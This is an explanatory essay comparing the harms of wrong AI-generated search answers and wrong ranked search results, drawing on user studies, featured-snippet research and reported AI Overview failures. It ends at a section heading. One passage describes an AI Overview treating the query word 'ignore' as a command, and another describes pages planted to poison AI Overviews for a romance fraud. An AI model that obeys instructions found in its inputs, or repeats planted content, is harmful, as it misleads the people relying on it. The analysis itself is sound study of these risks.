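# Wrong AI-generated search answers and wrong search results: which is the greater risk?

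## What is being compared, and what would make one risk greater?

For some 25 years, search engines mainly returned ranked results, which are lists of links to existing web pages in an order that the engine computes. Since 2024, Google, the largest search engine, has placed a generated answer above the list for some queries. A generated answer is a short piece of prose written by a language model (software trained on large amounts of text to predict which words come next), usually from pages it has just retrieved. Google calls its version an AI Overview, and Bing, Brave and DuckDuckGo have similar features.

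Ranked search results and AI-generated answers can both look reliable when they are wrong. People disagree about which leaves the public worse off, in good part because they mean different things by "risk".

### One query, two replies

Google's current guide for website owners uses the example query "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds". Ranked results for this query would appear as a column of about ten links, each with a title, the name of the site and a snippet, which is a few lines of the page's own text. The list might include a gardening magazine, a university's advice service, a company that sells weedkiller, a lawn-care firm and a forum thread. The pages will probably disagree on whether to spray the weeds or pull them, and the user decides which pages to open.

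The generated answer is a few paragraphs or bullet points of instructions: identify the weeds, treat them in a given season, and reseed the bare patches. The text comes with links to web pages. Since May 2026, Google has put many of these links right beside the words they support, and hovering over a link on a desktop computer shows the site's name, according to 9to5Google's *Google making links in AI Mode and AI Overviews a bit more direct*.

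### How a search engine produces each

Google produces the list of results in three stages, described in its guide to how Search works. First, programs called crawlers follow links from page to page and download what they find. Google then analyses each page, groups near-duplicates, picks one page to represent each group and stores the information in a large database called the index. Not every page is indexed. When a query arrives, software searches the index for matching pages and orders them by estimated quality and relevance, using hundreds of factors that can include the user's location, language and device. Google sells advertisements on the results page but does not accept payment for a higher rank. The process is automatic, so a high rank reflects an estimate of the page's quality and relevance, without anyone having checked that its statements are true.

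A generated answer starts from the ranked list of search results. Google describes the steps in *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, which *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes at length. The system first checks that the ranked results are relevant to the query, then passes snippets from them to the model. The model may also run further searches, a technique Google calls query fan-out. For the weedy lawn, Google's examples are searches about which herbicides work best, how to remove weeds without chemicals, and how to prevent them. The model then writes a reply from the retrieved material, and the system adds links to pages that support it. Basing the text on retrieved pages is called grounding. An ungrounded chatbot draws only on patterns it learned in training.

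The generated answer therefore inherits whatever is wrong with the pages that rank well, and the writing step can add errors that a list does not, such as combining advice about two different weeds into one instruction. The answer also draws on pages that may not appear in the list. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending queries through Google over 40 days in spring 2026 and found that 29.8% of the web domains cited in AI Overviews did not appear on the first page of results for the same query. Fan-out could explain some of that gap, since the extra searches return extra pages.

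### Most people now meet both on one page

The comparison is complicated because the same people see links and generated answers on the same screen. In August 2026, 77% of American adults said they see AI summaries in search results at least sometimes, according to Eddy's *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (2026). The share who said often or extremely often was 59%, up from 45% a year earlier. Google said in June that AI Overviews reached more than 2.5 billion people a month, according to EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users* (2026).

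It is harder to say how many searches bring up an AI Overview. *Google Search* (2026), an assessment by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media and technology for children, reports that AI answers appear at the top of most US queries. Xu and colleagues got an AI Overview for only 13.7% of their queries. The choice of queries probably explains much of the difference. Theirs were trending searches, which are mostly short strings of keywords. Such strings brought up an AI Overview 9.5% of the time, compared with 64.7% for queries phrased as questions, so someone who asks Google a full question about a lawn is more likely to see one.

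Users cannot turn AI Overviews off, but after searching they can select a filter that shows only web links (Google, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*). Google also offers AI Mode, in which the generated answer takes over the page and the user can ask follow-up questions. AI Mode accounted for 6.8% of searches in an October 2026 dataset from the traffic-measurement company Similarweb (Goodwin, 2026, *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*).

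For most searches, the realistic comparison is between links alone and links with an AI answer above them. An experiment that gives some people only a list of links and others only a chatbot isolates the effect of the format, but people on an ordinary results page can still scroll down to the links. They have further to scroll than they used to. *Google finds another way to push Search users to AI Mode* (Kerns, 2026) describes desktop searches that open with the AI Overview already fully expanded above the websites.

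### What makes each look reliable

Most people can't judge a claim about herbicides directly, so they rely on authority cues, the features that make information look trustworthy. In a list of search results, the main cues are rank, publisher, and agreement among results. *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) gives the example that a reader might trust the Library of Congress more than an unfamiliar domain. It also points out that a results page lets people see whether separate sources agree.

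A generated answer has other cues. Its prose is fluent, and it replies directly to the question, while a web page may address it only indirectly. It appears at the top of a page whose operator has a reputation for accuracy. Google (2024) wrote, in a post about early problems with AI Overviews, that people trust its search engine to provide accurate information. The answer also carries citations, in what Common Sense Media (2026) described as consistent visual formatting.

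The important difference is how much these cues vary. Publishers' names differ from one link to the next, so a reader who knows something about publishers can use them to tell a better page from a worse one, but fluency, directness and placement are much the same whether a generated answer is right or wrong. Rank has this weakness too, because some page always comes first, even when every page on the subject is poor. Citations could help readers separate good answers from bad, but only if they open them, because a link looks the same whether or not the page behind it supports the sentence. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for AI research, reported that when Nelson Liu and colleagues had people evaluate four early generative search engines in 2023, they measured how fluent and useful the answers seemed separately from how many statements the citations fully supported.

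### Risk as a product of five factors

An error does harm only if several things happen in a row. Someone has to read the source, the source has to be wrong, the reader has to believe it, nothing may expose the mistake before the reader acts, and acting on it must cost something. The expected harm is the product

H = N × e × b × m × c

where N is the number of searches in which someone reads the source, e the share of those in which it is wrong, b the share of readers who believe the error, m the share of believers who fail to catch it in time, and c the average cost of acting on it. The figures below are invented, to show how the arithmetic behaves.

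| | Ranked results | Generated answers |
|---|---|---|
| Searches (N) | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Wrong (e) | 20% | 8% |
| Believed when wrong (b) | 50% | 80% |
| Not caught (m) | 60% | 80% |
| Cost of acting on it (c) | $10 | $10 |
| Harm per error (b × m × c) | $3.00 | $6.40 |
| Total harm (H) | $600,000 | $512,000 |

In this example, people believe a wrong generated answer more readily than a wrong search result and catch it less often, so each error does more than twice as much damage. The generated answers still do less damage in total because far fewer of them are wrong. If their error rate rose from 8% to 10%, their total damage would be $640,000, more than that of the search results.

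Two questions are often confused here. The first is about harm per error, or how much damage follows when a source is wrong. The second is about total harm compared with the alternative, or whether people would be better or worse informed without generated answers. A person can accept that wrong generated answers are unusually persuasive and still think the public is better off with them. Showing that AI Overviews are right more often also doesn't refute a complaint about what happens when they are wrong.

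The formula is a simplification. For a list of ten links, "wrong" has to mean that the page the user relies on is wrong, which depends on the user's choice as well as the ranking. The factors also vary together. People may check more carefully when the stakes are high, and an engine may err more on some subjects than on others, so multiplying overall averages can give a misleading total. It is safer to calculate the product for each kind of query and then add the results. A search engine that improves its advice on lawns but gets worse on drug doses could lower its average error rate and do more harm. N may also change when the format does. Google stated in *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) that people who use AI Overviews use Search more.

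### Overreliance and calibrated trust

The middle of the formula, b × m, represents overreliance, which means acting on wrong information when checking would have revealed the error. Spatharioti and colleagues included a case of this in their experiment. Participants compared pairs of SUVs by the ratio of cargo space to length, using either a search engine that returned links or a tool that ran on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model in common use by early 2023. For the Toyota 4Runner in the last pair, the tool tended to give the cargo space with the rear seats up, but the task required the figure with the seats folded down. This made the roomier vehicle appear to be the smaller one. A participant who accepted that figure and chose the other car was overrelying, because checking the manufacturer's specifications would have revealed the error.

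When the tool's numbers were right, participants who used it chose about as accurately as those with links and finished sooner, so trusting it was not in itself the error. Calibrated trust, which matches how reliable a source is, would have served them best. Suppose a search engine's generated answers are right 97% of the time about when to reseed a lawn, but only 75% of the time about which weedkillers the local rules allow. A user with calibrated trust follows the reseeding answer and looks up the weedkiller rules, while a user who believes both answers equally will eventually use a weedkiller that the rules prohibit.

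Trust can also be too low. Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, cite a randomized study in which ChatGPT alone reasoned better about complex medical cases than doctors did, whether or not the doctors had its help. They suggest that the doctors using ChatGPT may have resisted correct advice. The formula above leaves out such losses because it covers only people who act on something false, but a full comparison of how well informed people end up would have to include them.

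### The case for each view

People who worry more about generated answers mostly argue that each error does more harm, starting from the fact that the user gets only one answer. Xu and colleagues write that Google used to choose what to surface and users chose what to read and whom to trust, whereas an AI Overview gives users a conclusion. If the magazine and the university disagree about spraying, a summary may obscure the disagreement that a list of results would show. Sadeddine and colleagues add that a ready-made answer discourages people from looking up and comparing several sources, and that the model may misrepresent the sources it gathers even when it cites them. Common Sense Media concluded that Google's AI answers are not safe enough to be the default for children, partly because the person affected by such failures can't see them.

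On the other side, a list of search results leaves judgment to someone who may have no training for it, and the pages in it may be advertising or rumour. A company that sells weedkiller, for example, has an interest in how the lawn question is answered. Combining several pages is also slow and difficult, as Spatharioti and colleagues note, and many real questions need several searches. Google argues that its AI Overviews give people the gist of such questions, that they are based on top web results, and that it has worked to keep them from appearing in data voids, where few good pages exist and poor ones rank well. Google has an interest in making this case, but there is some outside support on source quality. Xu and colleagues rated the domains that AI Overviews cited as more credible, on average, than the first-page results beside them, though an earlier study by Aral and colleagues, which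 used a coarser measure of credibility, found the reverse.

A summary can still be inaccurate even when it draws on better sources. Google warns on its help page that AI Overviews "can and will make mistakes" and advises users to check important information in more than one place. Checking uses up some of the time that the generated answer was supposed to save.

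## How do search results that rank well mislead people?

Traditional lists of links were never a safe baseline for judging AI-generated answers, although people who worry about those answers usually make that comparison. Wrong pages reach the top of search results for several reasons unrelated to language models. In one experiment on medical questions, people who saw a bad page of results gave worse answers than people who saw no results.

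### Why wrong pages rank well

A page can score well on relevance and quality without being true. In *The Positive and Negative Influence of Search Results on People's Decisions*, Pogacar, Ghenai and colleagues (2017) give the example of Hoxsey therapy, a cancer treatment that does not work. Popular search engines returned some pages explaining that it is ineffective and others claiming that it can help patients, and both kinds are relevant to the query.

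Popularity doesn't show whether a page is accurate, since a page that offers hope can attract many visitors, and ranking high brings it more. In an analysis of about 300 million clicks on one search engine, 32.5% went to the first result and 17.6% to the second, according to a 2015 paper that Epstein (2023) reprinted in testimony to the US Senate.

Higher-ranked pages get more visitors, so companies spend money on search engine optimisation, which is the work of trying to place their pages at the top of the results. By 2015, North American companies were spending more than $20 billion a year on it. *The SEO effect*, a study of search results on policy controversies in Italy, distinguishes "white hat" techniques, which follow the search engine's guidelines, from "black hat" techniques, for which a search engine will remove a site until its owner fixes it. A page that uses only white hat techniques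 can still give bad advice. For instance, a weedkiller company could build a page around the exact words that people with weedy lawns type, rank well, and recommend a product that most of those lawns don't need.

Some businesses pay to appear high in search results. Wei Zexi, a 21-year-old Chinese student with synovial sarcoma, a cancer, searched for other options on the Chinese search engine Baidu after chemotherapy and radiation had stopped helping. He found a hospital offering what it called an experimental treatment. The hospital's entry was a paid advertisement, and Baidu's page did not reveal this, according to Petrik in *Search results influence people’s decisions about treatment effectiveness*. Wei's family reportedly spent 200,000 yuan on the treatment, then about $30,650, and it didn't help. A friend using Google outside China found no scientific evidence for it, and Wei published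 a post denouncing Baidu shortly before his death in April 2016. After a public outcry, the Chinese government required search engines to mark advertisements clearly.

Conventional treatment had already failed Wei, so nobody can say that the advertisement caused his death. But his family spent a large sum on the advertised treatment, which also used up some of the time he had left. A second search, on another engine, revealed the error only after the family had paid.

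Data voids are a different problem, in which the search engine has few good pages to choose from. In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) traced one to the word "engineered". They recorded what people typed into Google to check a false or misleading article, which had warned Americans of an "engineered famine" caused by Covid lockdowns and vaccine mandates. Of the searches that included "engineered famine", 63% returned an unreliable news site in the top ten results, compared with none of those that used "famine" without "engineered".

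Reputable outlets had little reason to use that phrase, so most of the pages that matched it came from outlets that shared the article's view. Aslett and colleagues describe how such gaps in reliable results form. Low-quality publishers repeat distinctive phrases and encourage their readers to search for them. They also copy stories from one another, which makes a single claim seem to have several sources. Fact-checkers often take days or weeks to respond, and they never check most false stories.

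Users can land in a data void just by searching for an article's headline or web address. About 9% of the searches in that experiment did this. When the article was false, 77% of these searches returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. Part of that gap came from the article appearing in its own search results, but with it excluded, the figures were still 57% and 18%. People with weaker digital skills were more likely to search this way, so unreliable results tended to reach the users least able to judge them.

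The wording of a query can also favour one answer. "Does cinnamon help diabetes?" has the same main words as pages that recommend cinnamon for diabetes. White and Hassan found that, on average, about 81% of the top ten results for a query about a medical treatment reported that the treatment helped, 12% were inconclusive, and 7% reported that it didn't help. Some of the treatments work, so many of the pages reporting a benefit were right.

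A person who searches for a useless treatment is likely to get results that favor it. The wording of the query is probably only part of the reason. Pogacar and colleagues had trouble finding eight pages that called certain treatments unhelpful, which suggests that few people write such pages.

The last way to reach the top of the results is the featured snippet, which Google introduced in 2014. Software picks a passage from one page and shows it as the answer in a box above the other results. Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022) describe some of the failures in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*. In 2017, the query "presidents in the klan" produced a box listing four American presidents, although no president has belonged to the Ku Klux Klan. In June 2015, a search asking who the next president would be produced a box stating that Hillary Clinton was the next president, with text about ten reasons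 why she would win. In an ordinary list of results, that text would have looked like someone's prediction.

### When a bad page of results is worse than none

Pogacar and colleagues measured how much misleading search results can harm people's judgment. They asked 60 university students whether each of ten medical treatments works, including cinnamon for diabetes, melatonin for jet lag and insoles for back pain. According to Cochrane reviews of the clinical evidence, five of the treatments work and five do not. The students could answer that a treatment helps, that it does not help, or that the evidence is inconclusive.

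Each student answered two of the questions with no search results. For each of the other eight, they saw a page of ten results, which they could open and read. Half of these pages had eight correct results and two wrong ones, and the other half had the reverse. The researchers also varied whether the highest correct result ranked first or third.

| What the students saw | Correct answers | Harmful answers |
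|---|---|---|
| Mostly wrong results, highest correct one third | 23% | 41% |
| Mostly wrong results, highest correct one first | 23% | 35% |
| No search results | 43% | 20% |
| Mostly correct results, highest correct one third | 59% | 13% |
| Mostly correct results, highest correct one first | 70% | 6% |

An answer counted as harmful if it was the opposite of the truth, such as saying that a useless treatment works. An answer of "inconclusive" counted as incorrect but not harmful.

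Overall, mostly wrong results cut accuracy from 43% to 23%, and mostly correct results raised it to 65%, so the harm and the benefit were about equal. If every results page were one of these two kinds, searching would improve people's answers on average only if at least 48% of the pages were mostly correct. A search engine might easily reach that share across all medical questions but fall short on questions about treatments that don't work, because optimistic results about those treatments are wrong.

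Half the students who saw no search results knew that cinnamon doesn't help diabetes. None of those who saw mostly wrong results gave that answer, and only 38% of those who saw mostly correct results did. The students seemed reluctant to call any treatment useless. For the five treatments that don't work, those who saw search results chose "inconclusive" more often than "does not help". Search results did improve answers about caffeine for asthma. Only 8% of the students who saw no results knew that it helps, and even a page with just two correct results raised that share to 25%.

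The position of the highest correct result mattered less than the number of correct results. When most results were correct, accuracy was 70% if the top result was correct and 59% if the first two were wrong, but with 60 students that difference could be due to chance. When most results were wrong, having a correct one at the top did not improve accuracy, although harmful answers were somewhat less common.

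Students who said they knew the treatment well had some protection against wrong results. When most results were wrong, they answered correctly 34% of the time, compared with 20% for other students, but there was no sign that they did better than students who hadn't searched. Students opened an average of 3.7 pages before answering correctly and 3.0 before giving a harmful answer. Reading more may help, or more careful people may both read more and answer better.

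The students were young, were not ill, and could not change the query. The page they saw was also deliberately skewed, with results split eight to two. Pogacar and colleagues defend this split by citing White and Hassan's 81%. That defense is fair for treatments that don't work but weaker for treatments that do, since real results would rarely be 80% against them.

### When people see through a wrong result

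*Misinformation does not reduce trust in accurate search results* (Williams-Ceci, Macy and Naaman, 2024) reports a much more reassuring result from a much larger sample. In three online experiments, 3,196 Americans saw what looked like a Google results page (for some, with DuckDuckGo's name instead) for a question about Covid-19. Some pages had ten accurate results, while others had misinformation in place of one of the top three. Participants clicked on the result they would use to answer the question, then rated their trust in certain results on a five-point scale.

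Only 2.6% of people who saw the misinformation clicked on it, while an accurate result in first place drew 22% of clicks in the first experiment. A high position therefore brought very few clicks to a page people recognised as false. They also rated the misinformation about 1.6 points lower than accurate results, and its presence did not lower their trust in the accurate results around it.

The odds that someone clicked on an accurate result fell by 16% with each step down the list, but people trusted a result in eighth place about as much as one in second.

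The third experiment added warning banners. Google's existing banner, which said that results were changing quickly, made no difference to trust. A banner written by the researchers, which said that the reputation of the sources was unknown, lowered trust in accurate results by about a quarter of a point. Too few people rated the misinformation to show whether this banner also reduced trust in it. A general warning at the top of a page may therefore lower trust in good sources without much effect on trust in bad ones.

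The two studies tested different situations, so their results only seem to contradict each other. One difference is the kind of falsehood. For their first two experiments, Williams-Ceci and colleagues took extreme claims about vaccines from social media, showed them to 30 people, and kept the ones that those people most often picked out as false. For the third, they made up results with claims such as "Covid is a hoax". The low click rate is partly due to how they chose the claims. People don't need medical training to doubt that Covid is a hoax, but most don't know whether cinnamon helps diabetes.

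Participants' prior knowledge also differed. The first experiment took place in January 2022, when Americans had been arguing about Covid vaccines for more than a year, and 85% of its participants supported vaccination, so most probably had a view before they saw the search results. In the Pogacar experiment, students without search results were right 43% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among three answers, so most of them knew little that they could check the results against.

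The number of wrong results also matters. Each piece of Covid misinformation appeared among nine accurate results, so anyone who looked down the page could see that it stood alone. Agreement among results is one of the better authority cues on an ordinary page, but it misleads users when most of the results are wrong, as they were for Pogacar's students, who saw eight wrong results and two correct ones.

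The two studies also measured different outcomes. Pogacar and colleagues asked students what they believed about the treatment, while Williams-Ceci and colleagues recorded clicks and trust ratings but didn't ask participants whether they thought the vaccines were safe for children. Clicks don't capture doubts that people may pick up from a snippet without opening the result.

Both findings can therefore be true. People reject a falsehood when they recognise it and the rest of the page contradicts it, but they tend to follow one they can't recognise when most of the page repeats it. The second situation seems more worrying, because people often search for answers they don't know. Williams-Ceci and colleagues acknowledge that subtler misinformation might have been more convincing, and that their participants were younger, more liberal and more favourable to vaccines than Americans in general.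 The share of readers who believe a wrong search result, *b* in the formula for expected harm, could be a few per cent for one question and more than half for another.

### What rank does by itself

Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson ran the best-known experiments on ranking, and their results seem at first to show that people trust whatever is at the top. *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (2015) reports five experiments with 4,556 people in the United States and India. For each of the first three, the researchers recruited 102 people around San Diego and asked them to choose between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the candidates for prime minister of Australia in 2010. The participants knew almost nothing about either candidate.

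After reading short biographies, participants had up to 15 minutes with a mock search engine that gave everyone the same 30 real results over five pages. One group saw the results favourable to Gillard first, another saw those favourable to Abbott first, and a control group saw them in a neutral order. In the first experiment, the number of people in the two slanted groups who would vote for the favoured candidate rose by 48.4%. In the second, Epstein and Robertson disguised the slant by swapping one result near the top for one from the other side, and the rise was 63.3%. Three quarters of the people in the slanted groups showed no sign of noticing the bias in the first experiment, and 85% in the second.

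These percentages make the effect sound larger than it was. In *Watching the watchers*, Zweig works through the first experiment. Among the 34 people whose search results favoured one candidate, support for that candidate rose from 8 people to 22. Among the 34 whose results favoured the other, support for the other rose from 23 to 24. Epstein and Robertson added the two gains and divided the 15 new supporters by the original 31, which gives 48%. Those 15 people are 22% of all 68 participants. Zweig also points out that a search engine could favour only one candidate at a time, so adding the two gains overstates the effect it could have on an election.

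The shifts were smaller when people knew the candidates. Communications of the ACM reported that Epstein and Robertson repeated the experiment with 2,150 voters during India's 2014 election. The combined measure was 10.6%, and Zweig calculates that slanted rankings moved between 2% and 4% of all participants, depending on the candidate. The researchers got the paper's headline figure of 20% from the same experiment by leaving out people who had moved away from the candidate the ranking favoured.

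However, chance alone is unlikely to explain the pattern. The Daily Beast's *Could Google Rig the 2016 Election?* counted 60 comparisons across the five experiments, and all of them went in the predicted direction. But it also questioned how such large laboratory effects fit with how hard it is to swing elections.

The effect extends beyond opinions of candidates. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?*, used the same method with 1,137 Americans who had no strong views on artificial intelligence, fracking or the origins of homosexuality. The number who chose the favoured view rose by 25.0%, 30.9% and 17.8% respectively. These rises were measured in the same combined way, so the 25.0% represents 31 extra people out of 246, or about 13%.

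If people don't trust a result more for being at the top, the most likely reason order changes opinions this much is that it decides what people read. Epstein and Robertson's participants spent most of their time on the first of five pages, so those who saw a ranking that favoured Gillard mainly read pages that praised her. By contrast, Williams-Ceci and colleagues put all ten results on one page and made people scroll to the bottom before continuing, and Pogacar's students also had every result on one page. If so, a misleading ranking can harm even users who are sceptical of rank, because they don't look far enough down to find the pages that would have corrected them.

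### Searching to check a false story

Schools, governments and social media companies often advise people to search online when a story looks doubtful. Aslett and colleagues tested that advice in five experiments. They collected popular articles, in most experiments within two or three days of publication, and had six professional fact-checkers rate them. Ordinary Americans then rated the same articles, with or without encouragement to search first.

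In the first experiment, which recruited 3,006 people, those encouraged to search were 5.7 percentage points more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true, a relative increase of 19%. In the second, 1,010 people rated a false article, searched, and then rated it again. Of those who had correctly called it false, 17.6% switched to calling it true after searching. Only 5.8% of those who had been wrong switched to calling it false.

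The effect was still 6.6 points when the researchers used the same articles three to six months later, by which time fact-checkers could have assessed them. In a fourth experiment, on articles about Covid-19 at the height of the pandemic, the effect was 6.7 points.

The fifth experiment, with 1,677 people, is the most informative because a browser extension recorded the results Google showed them. Overall, searching raised belief in false articles by 10.7 points. The increase was concentrated among people who got at least a tenth of their results from unreliable sites. Those who saw only highly reliable sites believed the false articles no more than people who had not searched. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main experiment because people chose their own search terms, which affected their results, and someone inclined to believe a story may word the query differently. Still,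 it fits the account of data voids. Searching for a false story brought up at least one unreliable news site for 38% of people, compared with 15% for a true story.

Searching also raised belief in true stories, by 7.2 points in the first experiment and 15 in the last. The gains were largest for true stories from obscure outlets, where other coverage gave readers a reason for confidence that the outlet's name did not. Searching can therefore make people more confident in both true and false stories, depending on what support the search engine finds. For a false story in a data void, that support comes from other unreliable pages.

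Searching may also make people trust misleading content less. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated the credibility of misleading videos before and after searching for information about them, and the average rating fell from 2.2 to 1.9. These people seem to have doubted the videos from the start, and they may have found better pages than Aslett's participants did. Whether a search corrects or reinforces an error probably depends on the subject, the search terms, and how much reliable material is available.

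### The featured snippet, an answer box before AI

Of the earlier search features, the featured snippet is the most like a generated answer, because the user no longer has to choose a page. In a study of 112 million queries that Epstein and colleagues cite, snippets appeared for 12.3% of queries and cut clicks on the first ordinary result from 26.0% to 19.6%.

In *Featured Snippets and their Influence on Users' Credibility Judgements*, Bink, Zimmerman and Elsweiler (2022) tested how an incorrect featured snippet affects people's answers. They recruited 96 people in Britain and reused four of Pogacar's medical questions, chosen because most people in a preliminary survey were unsure of the answers. Participants answered each question before and after seeing a page of search results for it. One of the four pages had ten ordinary results, balanced between correct and incorrect. The other three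 had a featured snippet above nine ordinary results, and the snippet was correct, was incorrect, or contradicted the participant's first answer.

A wrong snippet cut the share of correct answers from 62.5% to 32.3%, or from 60 to 31 of the 96 people. A correct snippet raised it from 60.4% to 75%. With no snippet, accuracy hardly changed. The paper's test statistics are too large for that sample and appear to count each answer ten times, once for each result the participant rated. If they are divided by ten, the effects of the wrong and correct snippets are still clear, but the smaller changes in the other two conditions are not.

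So one wrong passage in a box did about as much damage as eight wrong results did in the Pogacar experiment, even with a balanced list directly below it. The comparison is loose, since the two studies had different participants and different answer options. Bink and colleagues also did not let people open the pages, so their participants could not check the snippet against its source. On a real results page, some would have checked, and the damage would presumably have been smaller.

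Participants' average certainty also rose after they saw the page, reaching 4.89 on a seven-point scale whether the snippet was wrong or correct. They rated featured snippets as more credible than an ordinary result in first place, by 7.8 to 6.5 on an eleven-point scale. By contrast, Williams-Ceci and colleagues found that rank alone does not raise trust, so the extra credibility seems to come from putting a passage in a box and presenting it as the answer.

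People even rated the wrong snippets as more credible than the correct ones, at 8.5 against 6.8. There was only one correct and one incorrect snippet for each of four questions, so the difference may be due to how those snippets were worded, but nothing in the ratings suggests that people could tell the two apart. After seeing a wrong snippet, 80% of those who had been unsure of their answer ended up with the opposite of the truth, compared with 44% of those who had felt confident.

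Featured snippets can change opinions as well as factual beliefs. *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes* (Bink, Schwarz and colleagues, 2023) reports that some users adopted whatever stance a snippet expressed on debated topics such as school uniforms, and used its reasoning to explain their view.

Epstein and colleagues used the Australian candidates again and put a slanted box above a neutral list. Among 177 Americans, support for the favoured candidate rose by 38.6% on the combined measure that Zweig criticises. The box crudely stated that one candidate was "the better candidate" and offered a few quoted phrases in support. People's ratings of how likeable or trustworthy the candidates were did not shift significantly towards the favoured one, so people seem to have followed the box's recommendation without changing their minds about much else.

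Noticing the slant helped in this case. The rise was 12.5% among people who reported bias and 44.4% among those who didn't. In an earlier experiment with 421 people, the researchers slanted the whole list, and those who noticed the bias moved further towards the favoured candidate than those who missed it. When only the box is slanted, a suspicious reader can compare it with the neutral list below.

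Without a list of results, people can't make that comparison. In a third experiment, 1,138 people asked a simulated voice assistant questions, and it gave one spoken answer to each, with no links. A single slanted answer raised support for the favoured candidate by 43.8%, and six raised it by 65.8%, again on the combined measure.

A featured snippet quotes a web page, so someone who doubts it can open the link, find the same words, and see who wrote them and what surrounds them. The software can pick a bad page or take a sentence out of context, as it did with the prediction about Clinton, but unlike a language model, it does not write new sentences.

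## How does a generated search answer go wrong?

A language model writes its own sentences, so a generated answer can contain an error that appears on no web page. These errors matter most in a comparison with ranked results, because a person who read the links instead would never have seen them. In other wrong answers, the model repeats something false or silly from a page it retrieved.

Each step in producing an answer, from interpreting the query to attaching the links, can introduce its own kind of error. MIT Technology Review's *Why Google's AI Overviews gets things wrong* groups these steps into retrieval and generation and traces every bad answer to a failure in one or both.

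### Misreading the query

In May 2026, Google's AI Overviews broke when people searched for the word "ignore". Google's head of search confirmed that the system had treated the word as a command instead of something to define, according to MediaPost's *The Word That Broke Google AI Overviews, Literally* (2026). The failure was probably harmless, but a conventional search engine could not have failed this way, because it matches the words of a query against pages. A language model receives the query in the same stream of text as its instructions.

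Small changes in a query's wording can affect whether a generated answer appears and whether it is correct. In *Search engines post-ChatGPT*, Memon and West (2024) describe trying three versions of one query in November 2023 on Google's test version of generated answers. "Problems with aborting pregnancy" produced no generated answer. "Problems with abortion" produced a sound one that cited suitable sources. "Problems with abort", a deliberate typo, produced a medical falsehood.

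Generated answers have remained inconsistent since the test version. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) reports that generative search engines responded inconsistently to queries with the same intent, and Common Sense Media got different answers when it repeated the same question. This makes errors hard to track down, since someone who repeats a search may not see the answer that misled somebody else.

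### Retrieving a bad page

When AI Overviews launched in the United States in May 2024, one of them advised people whose cheese slid off their pizza to "mix about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce". Fortune (2024) reported that the advice apparently came from a joke posted on Reddit 11 years earlier. Chirag Shah, who studies online search at the University of Washington, told MIT Technology Review that the post probably looked relevant to a query about cheese and pizza. The model then used the post without checking whether it was right.

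Another AI Overview began "Eating the right rocks can be good for you", apparently drawing on a satirical article from the Onion, according to a later Fortune article (2024). Google's *AI Overviews: About last week* explains that practically nobody had asked Google how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, so the query fell into a data void. The satire did address the question, and a geological software company had republished it online. The AI Overview linked to the company's page and repeated its content accurately.

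Both errors came from the source pages, and ordinary results for the same queries might well have included those pages too. But readers of those results would have had more information for judging the pages. They could have recognised a Reddit thread, and the Onion's name would have warned anyone who knew it, although that warning may already have been weaker on the software company's website.

Google responded with more than a dozen technical changes, including limits on satire and user-generated content. Xu and colleagues found that by spring 2026, social media, forums and video platforms supplied 14.2% of the pages that AI Overviews cited, compared with 41.4% of first-page results. Reddit supplied less than 1% of the citations. The glue answer is therefore not typical of the sources AI Overviews now use. However, Common Sense Media found Google's AI answers presenting forum and social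 media posts as equal in authority to medical institutions and peer-reviewed research, which makes the posts hard to tell apart from the other sources.

Some people put bad pages online so that search engines will find them. Ranked results have long had this problem. In 2007, Google changed its algorithm to stop "Googlebombs", pranks that made pages rank for unrelated phrases. Generated answers have the same problem. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* that the FBI says an Oregon man used manipulated AI Overviews to convince women he was a professional American football player. He and a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of women.

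Planted pages can affect both search results and generated answers, because both depend on what people publish. A list of results shows a planted page under its own site's name, while a generated answer presents the page's contents in prose that Google places above the results.

### Getting a good page wrong

A generated answer can mislead by leaving out context from an accurate source. In December 2023, Memon and West searched for "beneficial effects of nicotine" and got a list that included better mood and better concentration. The answer cited an article about why smoking is addictive, but left out the article's explanation that these are only the initial effects, before regular doses change the brain and bring on withdrawal symptoms.

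The "problems with abort" answer went further and reversed a finding. According to the answer, women who had abortions had four times the usual risk of infection and 2.4 times the risk of a postpartum haemorrhage. The cited Texas Tribune article gave those figures for women whose waters had broken too early and whose doctors monitored them without ending the pregnancy. The women who had ended their pregnancies were the comparison group, and they had about a quarter of the infection risk.

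Memon and West found that the model had copied some of the answer's words from the article and generated the rest from their query. They had searched for problems with abortion, and the article contained alarming figures in a passage about ending pregnancies. The model combined the two in the way the query suggested. Anyone who opened the article would have learned the opposite.

Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, got a similar reversal when she asked Google how many Muslim presidents the United States had had. The AI Overview answered that there had been one, Barack Hussein Obama. Obama is not a Muslim. The source was an academic book chapter whose title asked whether he was America's first Muslim president. Mitchell told MIT Technology Review that the system had interpreted the chapter to mean exactly the opposite of what it meant.

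Google wrote in 2024 that AI Overviews generally don't "hallucinate", or make things up, as other language-model products might. It attributed most errors to misread queries, misread language on web pages, or a shortage of good information. Memon and West partly agree, describing the abortion answer as a loss of context rather than the creation of new information. The distinction matters very little to the reader, because a real figure attached to the wrong group of women is as false as an invented one. It may also be harder to doubt, since the number and the publisher are both real.

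### Filling a gap with invention

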